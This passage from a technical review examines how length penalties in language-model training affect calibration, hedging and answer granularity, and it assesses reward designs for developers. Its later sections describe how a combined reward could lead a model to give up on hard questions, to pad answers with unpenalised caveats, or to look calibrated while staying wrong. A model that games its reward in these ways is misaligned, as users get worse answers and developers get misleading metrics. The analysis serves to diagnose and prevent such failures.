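so an ideal model would use it whenever its chance of being right was below about 57%. More than two tags in a response cost extra, which at least stopped the model from covering itself by repeating them. The share of wrong answers with a tag rose from 38% to 59%, so two in five still carried no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses that reached a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%, which probably explains much of that gain.

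A vaguer answer is another way to be brief and careful. Suppose a model is 40% sure of the day someone was born and 95% sure of the year. Giving the year alone closes the gap between confidence and accuracy from the other side, by making a claim the model can support. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, taught four models to do this:

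1. They sampled 20 answers to a question about the date or place of a famous person's birth or death.
2. They looked for the most detailed value that at least 16 answers shared. If the dates disagreed but the year was always 1879, that value was 1879.
3. They fine-tuned the model to give that value directly, or "I don't know" if there was no such value.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on dates for all four models, including from 38% to 70% for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral. Shortening every date to the year would have given 75%, so accuracy alone favours vague answers. Ellinger and Groh therefore also used a score that gives more points for detailed correct answers, zero for abstaining, and −1 for wrong answers. On that score, Ministral rose from −0.24 to 0.30 with fine-tuning, while shortening dates to the year gave 0.15. For the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, shortening dates to the year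 scored higher than fine-tuning (0.30 versus 0.16). On new types of question, fine-tuning also led Gemma to replace many abstentions with wrong answers.

The fine-tuned answers tended to be shorter as well as more cautious. A length penalty might break this link by favouring "1879" even when the model could correctly give the full date. Grading also matters, because a strict comparison with a reference answer would mark "1879" wrong. Ellinger and Groh did not ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage, so the results concern accuracy and detail, not calibration.

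Longer answers may need a separate confidence for each claim. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to put a confidence score after every sentence. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the format and the length together, using prompts that gave a target number of sentences. Reinforcement learning then rewarded scores that matched how consistently the model made the same claim across repeated samples. Among answers whose scores matched well, training gave up to twice the weight to those where the model had also accurately predicted how well they would match.

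Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, with no loss of accuracy, on a scale where 1 means the model's stated confidence perfectly matches its own consistency across samples. The evaluation generally capped answers at 256 tokens. This method comes closer than the others to training length and confidence together, though it taught length by example rather than by penalty. However, a model that gives the same wrong date in every sample with a stated confidence of 0.95 would match perfectly and still be overconfident.

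### Options for a developer who wants short answers

Most of the obvious precautions have some support, but usually from experiments that left out either the length penalty or the measurement of confidence.

| Option | Tested together with a length penalty? | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Leave hedges out of the token count | Only a relative of it, in Tsvilodub and colleagues' SURE reward | That it preserves hedges in final answers without encouraging padding |
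| Charge only correct answers for length | Yes, for accuracy and for admissions about hints | That stated confidence stays calibrated |
| Add a calibration term to the reward | Not in the experiments above | That it still works when length costs something |
| Train for calibration first, then ask for brevity | No, a prompt did the shortening | That a later round of length training would leave calibration intact |
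| Measure confidence on the trained model's own answers | Yes, by Lamparth and colleagues, who found the harm this way | Nothing about the check itself, though it repairs nothing |

Exempting hedges from the length penalty removes only one of the two pressures against them, because the reward model might still score hedged answers lower. If the reward model instead scores long answers higher, the model could pad its answers with unpenalized caveats. A cap of perhaps 15 exempt tokens would limit this padding. SURE works on a similar principle, since it doesn't penalize the first mention of missing information.

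Adding a calibration term to a plain length penalty can make a model give up on hard questions, even if its stated confidence stays honest. Suppose 1,000 tokens of reasoning would give a model a 25% chance of answering a hard question correctly, and each token reduces the reward by 0.0001. With a reward for correctness alone, trying earns 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 on average. With RLCR's reward, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.25² − 0.10, or about −0.04, while answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns almost exactly 0. The proof that RLCR can't be gamed assumes that the reward depends only on correctness and confidence, and a length penalty breaks that assumption.

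Applying the length penalty only to correct answers reduces the incentive to give up but doesn't remove it. With the full Brier term added to Arora and Zanette's reward, an honest answer has an expected reward of $p(p-\alpha f)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right and $\alpha f$ is the length penalty. At $\alpha=0.2$ and average length, giving up has a higher expected reward when $p$ is below 10%. Reducing the weight on the Brier term to $1-\alpha$, or 0.8 here, removes the incentive because the expected reward for an honest answer is then never negative. This combination looks like the most promising to try for questions with checkable answers.

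Advice and essays have no checkable answer, so a developer can't calculate a Brier score for them. The nearest substitute is a reward model corrected for its preference for high confidence, as in Leng and colleagues' work. A developer could also mix factual questions into the training and reward calibrated percentages on those alone. It is unknown whether this calibration would carry over to the tone of an essay, and there is some reason to doubt it, because wording elsewhere is only weakly related to stated percentages.

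Whatever the reward, a calibration check has to use answers that the trained model writes itself, because scores on a fixed set of answers can't show what training did. It should also report accuracy and average confidence separately at each level of difficulty. A model that has learned to give up on hard questions and report a confidence of 0 can have a very low ECE, and only its accuracy on those questions will show that it got worse at them.
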